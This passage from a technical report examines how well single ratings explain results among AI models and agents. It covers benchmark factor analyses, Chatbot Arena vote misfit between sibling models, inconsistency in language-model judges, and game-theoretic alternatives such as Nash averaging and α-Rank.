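Their more systematic test used 83 sets of three to nine models and checked how often majority voting gave a consistent order:

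| Three measures | Consistent order |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The four accuracy measures in this test differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one. Two of them usually agree and form a majority, which explains the second row. The last row is more informative because accurate models can lose to fast and concise ones there. A consistent order was also less common with more models. With three measures, the order was consistent in 98% of cases for three models and 80% for nine, compared with 94% and 14% for random rankings.

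Cycles were more common in an older collection of results for seven standard classification programs. When accuracy, training time and running time each counted as one vote, the programs had a consistent order on only 40 of 80 datasets.

The Borda count averages each model's ranks, which rules out cycles. But as with Elo, adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In 44 of the 57 HELM subjects, Gordienko and colleagues could reverse the order of two of the 15 most accurate models by adding one more. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from just above GPT-3.5 to just below it, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others.

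### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into one number per language model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope. If every slope were 1, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula with benchmarks as opponents. As in the two-parameter model, the slopes let the gaps between models vary but keep their order the same on every benchmark.

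The formula includes difficulty, so the index can compare models that took different tests. The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the full table. On the published index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variance between models on average, and on those with more than 40 scores it explains 81%. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks can't inflate these figures, because the variance is calculated within each benchmark. The figures are still somewhat optimistic, because Ho and colleagues tested the formula on the same 1,324 scores they used to fit its approximately 250 free parameters.

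The errors follow a pattern. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score.

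### How much the first component explains

Most other studies use principal component analysis. They rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread, which removes difficulty, and then find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models. This sum is the first component. With equal weights it would be the plain average, and its share of the variance would be the skill share. For rescaled scores, that is

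(1 + (n − 1) × r̄) / n

where r̄ is the average correlation between two different benchmarks. The first component has the best possible weights, so its share is at least this large.

Five recent estimates of how much one score explains range from 39% to 90%. The highest is from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and the lowest is from *CogBattery* (2026), which gives language models cognitive tests of the kind psychologists use. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both analyse scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the index.

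| Source | Models and tasks | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |
| *CogBattery* | cognitive tests | 39% |

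For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual figure for people taking cognitive tests at 40–60%.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the spread. Krakauer's five benchmarks all test knowledge, mathematics or code through text, while Epoch AI's include video, operating a computer and a factory-building game. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which could raise or lower its figure.

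On safety tests, one overall score may explain less of the variation in agents' results than it leaves unexplained. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a few models on four safety benchmarks, each with four different scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). The interaction between model and benchmark made up 59% of the random variance. The study also estimated how well a model's average would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with so few models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

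### What the second component captures

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is high for models that do well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant, but it matches the errors that Ho and colleagues found with a different method on similar data. Krakauer's second component, which explains 7% of the variance, separates school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and hard science questions.

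Studies disagree about how many components are real, partly because they use different rules. Parallel analysis, the usual rule, keeps a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in random data of the same shape. It kept five components in the data of Kearns (2026), which covered 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, but only one in Zhu's data, which covered 96 models. Even a small component stands out from chance when there are thousands of models. In Zhu's data, the second component needed a size of 1.57, in units where each benchmark contributes 1, and reached only 0.91. The rule is also strict about second components because it compares them with second components from random data, where the first has not already taken most of the variance.

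Predicting left-out benchmarks is a better test of whether the extra dimensions matter. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average. This advantage held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for decision-tree methods.

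Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, reached a similar result with individual questions, using data on 65 models and 163 tasks. A method that estimates several abilities used a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict that model's scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error below 7 percentage points. It did better than one that estimates a single ability.

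A dominant first component could reflect a single underlying ability in language models, but Epoch AI points out that it could also reflect developers working separately on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

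### Why a wide range of models inflates the first component

Suppose that a model's score on each of ten benchmarks is its general ability plus a specialised ability for that benchmark. The specialised abilities are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The share of the first component then depends on how much the models differ in general ability:

| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
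|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 91% |

The models are equally specialised in every row of the table. A study that mixes tiny models with the largest ones, or models from 2019 with models from 2025, belongs near the bottom, and a comparison of this year's best models belongs near the top. Mixing beginners and experts has the same effect on the cyclic share in games.

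To measure the effect of size, Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts. This lowered the average rank correlation between the 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, the skill share falls from 66% to 51%.

The sizes of many leading models are secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. Removing the trend over time lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. Both percentages are shares of the variance that benchmarks have in common, because factor analysis sets aside whatever is specific to one task, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains.

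In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test.

Krakauer analysed separate periods using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but says the sample is too small to confirm this. With only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

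Larger and newer models do perform better on most tasks, so removing the effect of size or release date also removes some of the real difference between models, as Zhu points out for release dates. Kearns therefore goes too far in concluding that the general factor is illusory and stands for model size. The unadjusted share is the right one for describing progress over several years. Someone choosing between models released in the same few months needs the share among those models, which is probably lower.

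## How much of the head-to-head results of language models does one rating explain?

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and either choose one or call a tie. The leaderboard's Bradley–Terry scores count a tie as half a win for each model. In the votes researchers have analysed, these scores explain almost all of the results, but they regularly underestimate how lopsided the votes are between two models of the same family.

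Xing measured the cyclic share in an early release of votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a much larger log and checked their findings on newer models.

| Analysis | Votes | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | 57,477, of which 15,001 entered the analysis | 64, of which 32 entered the analysis | includes models from 2023, such as Claude 2.1 |
| Bakshi and colleagues, main data | 1,799,991 | 129 | April 2023 to August 2024 |
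| Bakshi and colleagues, newer data | 135,634 | 53 | April to July 2025 |

### A cyclic share of 4.2%

Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models and 74 pairs, with about 200 votes per pair. The 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible pairs, and they leave 43 dimensions for the cyclic component.

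With each pair weighted by its votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%. In simulations of the same schedule without cycles, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of runs. The observed share had a p-value of 0.008, and the likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same p-value (0.007), with a statistic of 70.6 against an expected value of about 43. Subtracting the expected noise from both the cyclic component and the total leaves a cyclic share of a little under 2%.

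The effect on predictions is tiny. A forecast of 50% has a logarithmic loss of exactly one bit per vote. The best ratings have a loss 0.0034 bits per vote higher than that of the measured win rates. Part of that difference is noise, and Xing estimates the real difference at roughly 0.0013 bits. By the one-eighth rule given earlier, this corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in a pair's win rate. The favourite in a typical pair wins about two thirds of the decisive votes, so the ratings predict most of that margin correctly.

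Xing's result holds if the minimum is 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008), and more weakly if it is 50 (p = 0.046). The result depends more on how ties are treated. Counting them as half wins raises the p-value on the same 74 pairs to 0.06, and the evidence disappears if pairs with few votes are also included. Xing attributes the weaker evidence to ties pulling every log-odds towards zero. The test may also contribute, if the simulation overstates the noise in half wins. But the leaderboard also counts ties as half wins, so this dataset gives only borderline evidence of a cyclic component in the published scores.

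The larger datasets suggest a misfit of about the same size. Bakshi and colleagues report that in the 2023–24 log, the squared errors of the pairs' results were 1.71 times as large as random variation in the votes would produce. With 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million decisive votes, the excess is roughly 0.0011 bits per vote. The ratio for the 2025 votes was only 1.13, but each pair had fewer votes, so the excess was still about 0.001 bits per vote. Some of this excess may not be misfit, because votes by the same person are not independent and models can change over time.

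### Near-copies are easier to separate

Bakshi and colleagues expected ratings to fail most for closely related models, and they sorted the pairs by relationship before looking at any votes. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier k:

log-odds of i over j = k_ij × (r_i − r_j)

For unrelated models k is 1. A value above 1 means that the votes are more lopsided than the two ratings imply.

| Relationship | Example | k in 2023–24 (95% interval) | k in 2025 |
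|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and of June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Different generations from one lab | Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against common opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%.

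The large log contains 17 pairs of versions, 49 pairs of sizes and 119 other pairs from the same lab. The multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, separated code from other prompts, or gave every model a new rating each week. The weekly ratings matter because Arena shows new models often, and often against their predecessors. The multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when ties count as half wins. In 2025 there were too few votes to establish each multiplier separately, but the three together differ from 1 (p = 0.004).

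One explanation is that related models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an answer's appeal is the model's rating plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the reader. If two models' random parts tend to be high or low together, much of the randomness cancels when people compare their answers, and the difference in rating decides more of the votes. If the random parts are normally distributed, with correlation ρ between related models and zero between unrelated ones, the multiplier k is approximately 1/√(1−ρ). A multiplier of 1.37 then requires a correlation of 0.47.

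Pooling votes over different prompts can produce the same effect even if every comparison follows the ratings for its own prompt. Suppose a model leads its sibling by 0.5 in log-odds on every prompt, and so wins 62% of the votes. It also leads an unrelated model by 0.5 on average, but its lead is 2 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. It wins 88% of the votes on the first half and 27% on the second, or 57% overall. The votes between siblings are therefore more lopsided, even though the average lead is the same.

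Some evidence supports this account. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge answers by eight others to 200 Arena prompts. A model's success on a prompt had a correlation of 0.35 with that of other versions of the model, 0.27 with that of other sizes, and 0.09 with that of unrelated models. But when they sorted the real votes into 20 topics and gave each model a rating per topic, the multipliers did not fall. Prompts within a topic still differ a lot, so this doesn't rule out pooling as a cause.

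Similarity in the wording of answers also predicts which pairs of models have lopsided votes. In the 2025 data, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and the models' family added almost no predictive power once the analysis included wording. In the 2024 data, formatting was the best predictor, and family still added some predictive power. In both years, similarity in wording or formatting predicted lopsided votes better than similarity in meaning did. Being related makes models write alike, so these results don't show that similar wording itself causes lopsided votes.

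### A misfit without cycles

The sibling effect makes the results non-additive, but it cannot create a cycle. A positive multiplier never changes the sign of a rating difference, so the higher-rated model remains the favourite in every pair.

Take two versions of one model, New and Old, and an unrelated model, Other, with ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in log-odds:

| Pair | Ratings alone | With k = 1.37 for the two versions |
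|---|---|---|
| New beats Old | 60% | 63% |
| Old beats Other | 60% | 60% |
| New beats Other | 69% | 69% |

In the last column, the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.15 instead of zero, so no ratings fit exactly. The results are still strongly transitive, and the cyclic share is only about 0.7%, but with enough votes, Xing's test would reject the ratings.

The sibling effect also explains a small part of the total misfit. In the 2023–24 log, the three multipliers improve the likelihood-ratio statistic by 178, while the excess error described above is roughly 1,800. Possible sources of the remaining nine tenths or so include genuine cycles, votes that are not independent, and a curve of the wrong shape relating ratings to win rates.

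### Attention or similarity?

Xing's explanation for the misfit, described earlier, uses the same formula, but k is the attention people give to a difference, and it is small when the difference is hard to notice. Near-copies should be hard to tell apart, so the explanation seems to predict a k below 1 for them. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the votes imply a k above 1.

The contradiction depends on how similarity affects attention. Xing's formula allows any positive k, and two similar answers might be easier to compare because the reader has fewer differences to weigh. Related models tie more often, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Readers who notice no difference may call a tie, which excludes their votes from the decisive ones. That would fit the attention account, but it can't be the full explanation,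 because the multipliers stay above 1 even when ties count as half wins.

Xing's most direct evidence for unequal attention comes from a different task, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people's choices responded six times as steeply to the true difference as others' did. This shows that people differ in how sharply they judge, but not whether pairs of language models also receive different amounts of attention. The votes alone can't show whether they do, because Xing proved that different combinations of quality, attention and bias can produce exactly the same vote shares.

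Bakshi and colleagues get around this limit by tying k to facts known before the vote, such as the lab and the generation. Their method identifies which pairs are unusually lopsided but not why, and they leave open whether the cause is shared quirks, pooled prompts or differences among voters.

### What a better model gains

Correcting for the sibling effect barely changes the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 log, the average model moves by 2.2 Elo points and none moves by more than 8. No two siblings swap places, because the ratings depend mostly on votes between unrelated models, which make up about 89% of the total. In the 2025 data, a correction based on similar wording and formatting moves some models by up to 21 points.

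The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. A simulation by Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes are enough to estimate the win rate between two sibling models to within 3 points. Estimating it from votes against other opponents leaves an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many votes the lab collects, because the error comes from the rating formula.

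On votes left out of the fit, the correction improved predictions by 0.0014 bits per vote in the 2023–24 log (converted from natural-log units), almost all of it from predicting ties better. Correcting only the win rates improved predictions of votes between related models by 0.0004 bits. When the multipliers from the older log were applied unchanged to the 2025 models, the gain in predicting winners was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

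They also tested three models that must identify unusual pairs from the votes alone, including the general preference model described earlier, which can represent cycles. None of the three gained more than 0.0003 bits per vote overall, and all did worse than plain ratings on pairs of language models absent from the training data.

This is weaker evidence against cycles than it looks. The total misfit is only about 0.001 bits per vote, spread over 2,650 pairs. The general preference model has four extra numbers per language model, or about 500 in all, and may fail to find such a faint pattern even if it exists. The result does show that adding cycles to the ratings improves vote predictions very little.

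### Closely matched and newer models

As in games, the cyclic share is probably higher among closely matched models than in a mixed population. Xing's typical error of 2 percentage points corresponds to about 15 Elo points. If errors don't shrink as models get closer in rating, they would produce a cyclic share of about 15% in a group whose ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. The sibling effect does shrink, since k multiplies the rating difference, but the rest of the misfit might not.

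Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a cycle in Arena's win rates for tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro still beat all the other models. Gharat and colleagues write that such violations of transitivity are common in this kind of data, but in every table they examined, one model beat all the rest.

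Like any measured cycle, this one could be due to chance unless each of the three win rates is clearly different from 50%.

The measurements above use human votes from July 2025 or earlier. Language models have improved a lot since then, so one rating may explain a different share of current models' results.

### Language models as judges

Each Arena prompt normally receives one vote on one pair of answers, so the votes cannot show whether any single voter is consistent. A language model used as a judge can compare every pair of answers to the same prompt, so researchers can count how often it contradicts itself.

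Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions in which a language model judges pairs of answers. They chose trios of models with large or small gaps in quality and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences contradicted each other:

| Trio of models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
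|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clear leader, then two close models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close models, then a clearly weaker one | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Neighbours close throughout | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other most often when the models were close, as expected if it ordered the answers correctly apart from some noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates hardly depend on the models and are not far below 25%, the rate coin tosses would produce if every comparison had a winner. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't distinguish the answers by quality and that its verdicts reflected biases instead, such as favoring the answer in a particular position. Each row uses only one trio, so small differences between rows mean little.

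Pokharel and colleagues studied housing and emergency decisions by three smaller judges, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges' coefficients of consistency ran from 0.79 to 0.93, which for hundreds of cases means that about 2% to 5% of triples were circular. The cases ranged from mild to severe, so most triples contained easy comparisons, whereas Xu and colleagues deliberately included closely matched models. The smaller judges are therefore not necessarily better than GPT-4-Turbo.

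Pokharel and colleagues also found that the rate of circular triples stayed about constant as they included more cases. They took this as a departure from the Bradley–Terry model, in which they had proved that the rate falls with the square of the number of items. This conclusion doesn't follow, because their proof assumes that every added item extends the range of ratings, so that most triples become easy to judge. In the experiment, the smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones. A random sample has on average the same fraction of circular triples as the set it comes from, so the rate would have stayed about constant however the judges made their errors.

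*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for eight small judges, which compared summaries of news articles and replies in conversations. When they judged which reply was more engaging, the average cycle rate was 44%. With one verdict per pair, a plain rate of circular triads could not exceed 40%, because each conversation had six replies, which form 20 triples, and at most 8 of these can be circular. The 44% figure probably also includes verdicts that changed when the two replies swapped places, so it is not comparable with the rates above.

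### From inconsistent verdicts to cycles between models

A judge can contradict itself on individual prompts without producing a cycle between models. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare all pairs of 20 models and averaged its preferences over the instructions. They found no cycles among the 1,140 trios of models, but a few appeared when they asked for only one verdict per comparison, with the answers in random order.

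The reason is partly arithmetic. In the closest trio of models, 8.5% of the instructions had contradictory preferences. Even if all of these looped in the same direction and the models were evenly matched on the other instructions, each model would beat the next only 54% of the time. Loops in opposite directions cancel, and a difference in quality of more than a few points breaks the cycle.

Conversely, pooling prompts can create a cycle even when the verdicts on each prompt are consistent, just as pooling tasks can. Pooling voters with different tastes can do the same. Better judges would not remove such a cycle, because nobody made a contradictory judgement. The cycle would reflect a real disagreement about which model is best for which purpose, and separate ratings for each kind of prompt or voter might explain it.

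To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs several verdicts from the same judge on the same answers. If the loop disappears when the judge repeats its comparisons or sees the answers in the other order, noise or position bias caused it. If the loop remains, the judge may be weighing different qualities in different pairs, such as accuracy in one and clarity in another. Pooling created the loop if it appears in the pooled table but not in the results for any single prompt.

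Xu and colleagues found that rankings could be unstable even without a cycle. AlpacaEval normally compares every model with one fixed opponent, and the ranking with Llama 3 70B as that opponent differed from the ranking with Claude 3 Opus. Apart from noise, the ranking can change only if the win rates violate strong transitivity, which is a weaker failure than a cycle.

### Does filtering remove error or real structure?

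Several researchers treat inconsistent comparisons as errors and remove them. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to filter them out of a judge's training data and notes that changes to the judge's prompt had brought only limited improvement.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, filter comparison graphs before computing ratings. They added four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark with eight categories. Two judges, GPT-5 and the smaller M-Prometheus-14B, compared all pairs of 20 models on every version of each question, which gave 50 graphs per category for each judge. The filter counts the loops of three and four models in each graph and keeps the 25 graphs with the fewest loops.

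They measured success by the distance between the resulting ranking and the Arena leaderboard, where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse order:

| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the filtered graphs | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Ratings without filtering | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Number of wins, without filtering | 0.065 | 0.074 |

Filtering improved the rankings on average, but made them worse for the humanities with both judges. With GPT-5 as judge, nearly all of the average improvement over unfiltered ratings came from two categories, extracting information and writing. With M-Prometheus-14B as judge, counting wins was enough to get more than half of the improvement.

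Many of the removed comparisons were probably errors. Before filtering, graphs with more short cycles gave rankings further from the leaderboard, under both judges. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern across judges. They estimated how sharply each judge separates answers, using only the comparisons. On the summaries, this estimate correlated 0.90 with having few cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human scores, though the 0.72 is rough because there were only eight judges.

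But agreement with the leaderboard cannot show that the filter removes only errors, because the leaderboard is a single Bradley–Terry ranking of votes pooled over all kinds of prompts. If some models are better at one kind of question and worse at another, the leaderboard already omits that pattern, so deleting it does not reduce the filter's agreement with the leaderboard and may increase it.

Judges form more loops when answers are close in quality, as GPT-4-Turbo did, so removing graphs with loops also tends to keep the questions that separate the models clearly. Win rates on these questions are more lopsided than on ordinary ones, which spreads the ratings out and makes the win rates they predict too extreme. This selection also makes the cyclic share too low, so measuring it before filtering gives a better estimate of how much one rating explains.

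Cycles do not always make a ranking unstable, either. Of the three judges that Pokharel and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 7B was the least consistent on three of the four datasets, yet its rankings agreed better between two runs than the other judges' rankings did on all four datasets.

A more informative test would check whether the removed loops return, since only those that don't are safe to treat as random error. After filtering on one set of verdicts, researchers could have the judge compare the same answers again, with the order swapped or the instructions reworded. Loops caused by noise would appear in either direction about equally often, while loops caused by a stable preference would keep their direction. Repeating the test with a different judge, or with people, would show whether the stable loops come from the first judge's preferences or from the answers themselves.

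## How can agents be compared when no single rating fits?

When ratings explain little of a win-rate matrix, an analyst can publish a different kind of score, or more than one number. Most alternative scores come from game theory and are mainly meant to fix one fault of ratings, which is that adding a copy of one agent changes the ratings of others.

### Adding a second scissors

Suppose that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 80% of the time, and that each agent's rating is its average log-odds of winning, counting even odds against itself. An 80% win rate has log-odds of 1.39 and a 20% win rate has −1.39, so all three ratings are zero. Then a second scissors joins, with the same win rates as the first and even odds against it. Rock now has two opponents it usually beats, so its rating rises to (1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 + 0)/4 = 0.35. Paper's falls to −0.35, and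 both scissors are rated zero. Rock now ranks first and paper last, although the win rates among the original three agents have not changed.

More copies make the distortion larger:

| Number of scissors | Rating of rock | Rating of paper | Predicted rate at which rock beats paper (actual: 20%) | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.04 | −1.04 | 89% | 36% |

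Adding near-identical copies of scissors lowers the cyclic share, even though it makes the prediction for rock against paper worse. The share falls because most pairs then include a scissors, and the ratings predict the results of those pairs roughly correctly. A low cyclic share can therefore result from having many near-identical agents.

Rock's lead is useful to someone choosing between rock and paper if players really do choose scissors more often, but it only reflects the list of entrants if one developer entered the same scissors program under ten names.

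Developers have reasons to try this on language-model leaderboards. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of manipulation on public leaderboard data, including inserting irrelevant models. Each could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. In simulations based on Arena data, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that submitting one extra copy of a model could gain about 8 places on average, for some models and some specialised leaderboards.

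That second gain, unlike the one in the table, comes from noise in the ratings. Those leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and the models that gained had scores close to many others. Two copies of a model get two noisy ratings, and the developer benefits from the better one. A scoring method that handles exact copies perfectly would not stop this, because noise makes the copies look like different agents.

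### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to make scores independent of copies. It treats the log-odds matrix f as a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents with weights p_j, and the payoff is the log-odds that the first player's agent wins. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture that no agent beats on average:

Σ_j p_j f_ij ≤ 0 for every agent i

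If several mixtures qualify, Nash averaging uses the one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread. Agent i's score is its average log-odds of winning against that mixture. The best possible score is zero.

In the example with two scissors, let a, b and c be the weights of rock, paper and the two scissors together. The scores are 1.39 × (c − b) for rock, 1.39 × (a − c) for paper and 1.39 × (b − a) for each scissors. The three scores sum to zero and none may be positive, so all are zero and a, b and c are each 1/3. Any split of the last third between the two scissors would satisfy this, and maximum entropy selects the equal split. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and all four agents tie, as the original three did before the copy joined.

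Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that adding copies of an agent never affects the result, but their proof overlooks tables with more than one equilibrium. Suppose A and B are even, A beats C with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 2. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The one with maximum entropy is half A and half B, which gives C a score of −1.5. If we add a second copy of B, the maximum-entropy equilibrium puts a third on A and on each of the two copies of B, and C's score drops to −1.67. The theorem holds if the original table has only one equilibrium, as most tables of measured win rates do, because exact ties are rare.

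### Ties and sudden jumps

Every agent with a positive weight scores zero, so Nash averaging often produces a large tie for first place. In the three-agent table from the start, the weights are 40% for A, 19% for B and 40% for C, and all three tie. A tie is a reasonable result for a cycle, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a full ranking.

When one agent beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight. An agent that wins 49% of its games against the top agent gets none, however well it does against everyone else. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, Nash averaging puts A first, while Elo wrongly ranks B first. But Nash averaging also ties B and C at −0.41, because only their results against A count.

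In a published review for NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, one of the paper's reviewers recognized this score from earlier research on "duelling bandits", where a program learns the best option from paired comparisons. That research measured each option by how badly it loses to the overall winner.

A small change in one win rate can also overturn the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues give a family of three-agent games that includes these two:

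| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 81% | 82% |
| B beats C | 81% | 82% |
| A beats C | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Scores of A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.55, −0.10 |

B drops from a tie for first to last place, behind an agent that it beats 82% of the time. Without draws, it takes about 1,600 games to separate 52.5% from 50% by two standard errors, so the ranking could easily depend on noise. Balduzzi and colleagues proved a weaker kind of stability, in which a mixture computed from a slightly wrong table is at most slightly beatable in the true one. That result is useful for choosing a team of agents but not for reading a ranking.

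### The Atari result and later work

Nash averaging also works on tables of agents and tasks. It treats the table as a game in which one player chooses agents to get high scores and the other chooses tasks to keep the scores low. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, after rescaling the scores on each game to run from 0 to 1. The human baseline tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had not yet surpassed people, and that programs looked better on average score because the benchmark had too many games that suited them.

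*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added newer programs to the comparison, and the human was no longer among the leaders. The human ranked 18th by average score and 7th under the paper's own rating method, explained below. Under that method, Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tied for first.

The 2018 tie was also fragile. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) ran Nash averaging on eight older programs and got a four-way tie in which only 4 of the 54 games had any weight. When a human and a random player were added, the human replaced one of the four leaders, and only one of the four games kept its weight. Without rescaling, all the weight went to the skiing game, because its scores were large negative numbers.

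Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, which makes rescaling unnecessary. Rainbow ranked first among the original eight programs under all nine voting rules they tried. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) later combined votes with an adversarial choice of games. They gave each program one of four grades per game, based on its quartile, and Rainbow still came out strongest. The four-way tie therefore probably resulted largely from comparing rescaled scores across games.

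Lanctot and colleagues recommend one of the nine rules, maximal lotteries, which finds the same kind of equilibrium as Nash averaging but in a table of vote margins. To get a full ranking, they remove the winners and solve the game again for the remaining agents, much as Czarnecki and colleagues did to sort agents into layers. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 88%, this gives the order A, B, C. The ranking now reflects the result between B and C, but it still doesn't reflect how much each agent wins by.

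Maximal lotteries protect against copies of agents but not against copies of tasks. Lanctot and colleagues think this is right, because an evaluator may want to give some tasks more weight. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a website where anyone can submit prompts needs both kinds of protection. Extra weight makes sense when a thousand people ask similar questions, but not when one person submits the same question a thousand times. The table of results looks the same in both cases, so no formula can distinguish them without information about where the prompts came from.

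### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a model of evolution. A population of m players all use the same agent until one of them switches to another at random. Players then tend to copy whoever is more successful, until the new agent has either taken over or disappeared. If its payoff is higher than the old agent's by d, the probability that it takes over is

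(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

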